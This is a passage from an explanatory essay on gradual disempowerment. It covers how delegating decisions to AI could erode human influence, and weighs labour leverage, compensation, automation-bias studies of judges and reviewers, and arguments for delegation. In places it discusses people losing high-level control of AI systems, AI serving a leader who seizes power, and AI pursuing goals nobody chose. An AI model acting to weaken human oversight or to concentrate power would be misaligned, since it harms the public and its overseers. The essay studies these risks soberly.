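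After successful appeals, the department behind Robodebt corrected individual debts but kept its method. If this became the usual response to automated decisions, people could still object but would rarely change how an organisation decides. It would be a worse sign if governments admitted that a system was faulty but said they could not replace it. British ministers could abandon the exam model in 2020 because schools had already supplied other grades. If a minister wanted to do the same but had no staff able to make the decisions, the objections would have come too late.

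Opinion polls on delegation could be misleading. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking human influence directly, for example by measuring how many major corporate decisions AI makes. Suppose that number rose over ten years, and the share of Americans willing to let AI make the final decision on loans rose from fewer than 1 in 10 to more than half. People might have changed their minds because they had good experiences with the software, or they might have stopped objecting because they no longer knew of a lender where a person decided. Asking whether they would prefer a human decision if one were available would help distinguish these explanations.

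## Does defending jobs also defend human control?

According to the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, governments and companies serve people partly because they need people's work. If this is right, workers who fight layoffs may be protecting human control over society, even if they care only about their wages. It would then matter less that people organise against job loss and ignore the delegation of decisions to AI.

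### How work gives people influence

Kulveit and colleagues start from states' need for their citizens' labour, taxes and military service. They cite Charles Tilly's 1990 argument that this need made states more responsive. A government that wanted skilled workers had a reason to pay for schools, and one that wanted a motivated army had a reason to extend political rights. Even a dictator needs people to staff the security forces, and those people can refuse orders.

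Companies need people as workers and as customers. In the United States, labour has received around 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. Consumers can get companies to produce what they want mainly because they earn money by working.

AI could weaken this influence in four steps:

1. AI becomes able to do most work better or more cheaply than people.
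2. Companies and governments get more of their income from AI and less from people's work.
3. Strikes and refusals to cooperate cost them less.
4. They have less reason to give people what they want, even if everyone keeps the vote.

Suppose a government raises $80 of every $100 in revenue by taxing people's work. A strike by half the workforce would cost it $40 of every $100 while the strike lasted. If AI profits came to supply $90 of every $100 and taxes on work the other $10, the same strike would cost it only $5.

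Kulveit and colleagues see a precedent for AI's effects in "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue. These states tax their citizens little, so citizens take less part in politics, and the government can use its wealth to keep elites and the army loyal. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes a similar comparison and urges governments to tax AI before they lose the incentive to look after their people. It exaggerates when it says that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Many live comfortably but have little say in government, which is closer to Kulveit and colleagues' warning that prosperity could hide a loss of influence.

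*Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) offers Norway as a counterexample, a democracy that invests its oil profits in a fund that plausibly benefits most citizens. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it still depends on its citizens' work and taxes. Pensioners are a harder case for the theory. Most have no labour to withhold, but politicians court them because they vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026) similarly predicts that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. A defender of the theory could reply that pensioners live in states whose soldiers, officials and taxpayers are still people. This reply is hard to test because nobody has seen a democracy that doesn't depend on people in those roles.

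### Job loss as an extreme risk

At a 2023 Senate hearing, Richard Blumenthal quoted Sam Altman's warning that superhuman intelligence might threaten humanity's existence, and suggested that Altman may have been thinking of jobs. People on Twitter mocked Blumenthal. In *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, the AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone argues that job loss and the threat to humanity's existence may be more closely related than they sound.

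If AI does almost all the work, she argues, people could end up with very little control over the resources they need to survive. Following Kulveit and colleagues, she describes an economy that gradually reorganises itself around AI and stops maintaining the supply chains people depend on. She acknowledges that this requires AI to surpass people at most cognitive tasks, employers to automate most valuable work, and people to lose high-level control of the AI systems in the economy. The last condition is especially important, because people who kept that control could be unemployed and still safe.

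Whittlestone suggests asking whether people should keep certain jobs in politics, the economy and infrastructure because of the power those jobs carry. By that standard, the jobs of a few hundred people who run a power grid could be more worth defending than thousands of call centre jobs. The existing backlash does not follow these priorities, since actors have gone on strike over AI but the officials who draft regulations have not.

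Workers can also keep their jobs without being needed. If a law forced a lender to keep 20 loan officers whose work its model could do, they would keep their wages, but a strike would hardly disrupt lending. They would have leverage only if the law also required their signatures, and the lender could lobby to change that law. A campaign that saves jobs employers no longer need therefore protects very little of the influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

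### Money without leverage

Many fights over job loss could end in compensation. In *AI & Jobs*, Leicht argues that a universal basic income would keep people solvent but do little about their loss of power. They would have some influence as consumers, but a government could stop the payments once people had no leverage left. Kulveit and colleagues add that relying on the state for income would give the state leverage over people.

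Many workers might accept such a deal. In Jacobs's survey, most people said they would leave their job for a guaranteed income equal to their salary. Those who thought AI was more likely to automate their job would accept slightly less. This is only a correlation, and pessimists may simply expect less. If fear does lower the income people would accept, they will give up their leverage for the least money when they are about to lose it anyway. Respondents were not asked what they would want in return for political influence.

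Compensation may not resolve the grievance either. Jacobs cites research in which welfare payments did not stop workers displaced by technology from moving towards populist parties.

Owning capital might protect people better than receiving payments. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that a state could use AI taxes to give everyone money, require them to invest it and let them spend only the returns. Someone with $400,000 invested at 5% would receive $20,000 a year without the government having to approve each payment. Leicht considers giving everyone a share of computing power, which they could use or sell. He thinks this might be more durable than cash but doubts that voters would want it.

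Kulveit replies that property rights also depend on a state that enforces them. The essay points out that people's savings already depend on this. The disagreement is about whether a state that no longer needed its citizens would keep protecting their property.

People may get better terms if they bargain while employers still need them. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay from May 2026, doubts that AI companies can design a lasting settlement for everyone else, because such settlements usually come from pressure by the people affected. Its example is the New Deal, which Franklin Roosevelt's advisers designed amid sit-down strikes and rival populist movements. The strikers occupied factories that the owners needed them to run. The essay expects a real backlash against AI only after unemployment has risen by about two percentage points, when more people would be out of work and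 so unable to strike.

### Jobs without authority

A union could save every job at a lender and still leave the decisions to software, if the loan officers simply approved whatever the software recommended. How likely this is depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice and discount information that contradicts it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes evidence of this bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. According to the report, the strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

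Alon-Barkat and Busuioc looked for automation bias in three Dutch experiments and did not find it. Participants played school board members who had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a written evaluation and a score from 1 to 10 that was supposedly 95% accurate at predicting performance. Some read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and others that consultants had. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to choose which to believe.

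| Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% | No |
| 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% | No |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% | Yes, less reliance on the algorithm |

The civil servants took part in February 2021, shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which probably made them wary of algorithms. Among those who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the difference was not significant. The experiments are good evidence that people do not automatically obey algorithms, but participants made only one decision and had a written evaluation that plainly contradicted the score. A loan officer with a long queue may not have time to look for such a contradiction, or anyone to point it out.

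Judges in Kentucky did respond to advice. Court staff there scored defendants from 0 to 24 on their risk of missing court or being arrested again. A new charge while another case was pending, for example, added 7 points. Judges saw whether the risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law recommended that they not demand money bail from anyone who scored 13 or less. Because the scoring method stayed the same, Albright (2025) could separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the prediction in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*.

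Before the law, judges set no money bail in 31% of low-risk and moderate-risk cases. That share then rose by about 15 percentage points, the increase of roughly 50% that Ozer and colleagues cite. But the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which they had done in only about 80% of cases before. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases near the cutoff. Judges still required money bail in about half the cases where the law advised against it.

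McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that elected legislators made the recommendation and the software supplied only the score, so some of the judges' authority had passed to the legislature rather than to a machine. The change may also have been short-lived. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite a study showing that Kentucky's increase in releases almost disappeared within a few years. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that reforms using risk tools in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no impact on incarceration.

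The first randomised field trial of such advice, which covered 1,891 cases, also had a null result. The judge saw the software's recommendation in only some of the cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports that the judge went against the recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report in *Man and Machine* (2026) that seeing the recommendation made no significant difference to how often the judge was wrong about who would reoffend. They also reviewed the wider research and concluded that algorithmic advice has had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. They found no sign that judges rely on it too much. Most of this evidence concerns simple scoring tools in American courts.

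These judges behaved very differently from the Cigna doctors who rejected insurance claims in batches. Judges decide individual cases in public and under their own names, while the doctors worked for the insurer. People therefore seem to approve software's decisions without real review more because of workload and incentives than because of a general urge to obey machines. If that is right, unions could protect workers' authority as well as their jobs by bargaining for enough time to read each file and the right to overrule software without penalty. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues that algorithmic management weakens workers by breaking up their common bargaining position, and recommends extending collective bargaining to cover it.

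AI agents could make real review harder. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing agents wears down the attention and skill that oversight requires. An agent produces plans, actions and text faster than a person can read them, and repeatedly asks for approval. Much of their evidence comes from older forms of automation and from programmers' own accounts, so it does not show how quickly a judge's or loan officer's attention and skill would decline. But it concerns prolonged use, which the Dutch experiments did not test. Mitchell and her colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and having them practise their skills.

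An organisation can check whether its reviewers are really examining the software's recommendations. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes monitoring how often officials overrule the software and whether they approve its recommendations too quickly to have checked them. Approval speed is easier to interpret than the overrule rate, because an official who approves a complicated case in two seconds cannot have read it.

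### Could delegation serve people better?

People often decide badly, though the argument so far has treated human authority as worth keeping. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study by Kleinberg and co-authors that compared bail judges with a machine-learning model. The judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk of misconduct nearly as often as those with a 48% risk. In simulations, following the model could have reduced misconduct, mainly missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without more misconduct. It could have done this while also reducing racial disparities.

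A defendant whom a judge would jail but the model would release has little reason to demand human control. If software regularly made decisions this well, weak opposition to delegation would be sensible, and a campaign to protect the judge's role could harm the people judges are meant to serve.

But in another study in the review, a tool already used in courts made recommendations that were less accurate than the judge's own decisions and unnecessarily harsh. In a third study, a minority of judges outperformed the algorithm, apparently because they made better use of details it did not consider. These results favour delegating some decisions over replacing every judge.

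People can also disagree about what makes a decision better. *Judge AI* (2026) gave a language model the same cases that human judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The model followed the law more accurately than the judges. Its strict approach closely matched that of students, whom most people would not consider qualified to judge. People who want judges to apply precedent will count this strictness in the model's favour, but those who think judges should temper the law with judgement may not.

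*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes the broadest case for delegation. It compares human control when AI is far more capable to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. It also argues that well-aligned AI, which reliably serves human interests, could increase people's effective control. Its author guesses that everyone losing power despite such AI is ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

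Kulveit replies by asking whom the AI would be aligned to. If a government's AI served the state as an institution, officials might end up approving whatever it proposed. If it served the president personally, a republic could become a dictatorship. In either case, an AI can follow instructions perfectly without serving the people its decisions affect.

Concentrated power is also a reason to defend some jobs. A leader who wants to seize power illegally needs soldiers to obey and officials to process the orders, and some of them may refuse. Obedient AI would remove that obstacle. Someone who accepts software deciding bail or loans could therefore still want humans to keep their jobs in the army, the police and the senior civil service. This is close to Whittlestone's suggestion, although she starts from the fear that humanity as a whole will lose power.

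### What each side has to assume

Whether weak opposition to delegation is a problem depends on assumptions about alignment, ownership and the ability to take authority back:

| Question | Weak opposition is a problem if | Weak opposition is reasonable if |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does the AI serve? | It serves an institution or a few leaders, or pursues goals nobody chose | It serves the people its decisions affect |
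| Who owns the wealth it produces? | A few people do, or everyone else relies on payments the state can stop | Most people own a share, and the state protects it |
| Can people take authority back? | They have lost the skills, the alternatives or the leverage to do so | They keep all three, and voting still changes what governments do |

A person can accept some of the assumptions in one column without accepting the rest. For example, AI could make excellent decisions for everyone while its owners kept nearly all the wealth. Broad ownership would not help much if the AI ignored its owners' wishes.

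The ability to take authority back matters most when people are unsure about the other two. A court that can return bail decisions to its judges can try software and stop using it if it proves too harsh. Without that option, the court needs to be confident in advance that the software will keep serving defendants and the public. Supporters of delegation therefore have their own reason to want trained people and working alternatives.

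People could also disagree about whether permanent delegation would be a loss. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a future in which people remain numerous and prosperous but have permanently lost any meaningful influence over where civilisation is going. They note that judging this outcome requires deciding which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count. Someone who values good decisions above all might be content with that future, while someone who thinks people should govern themselves would object even if the AI never made a mistake.
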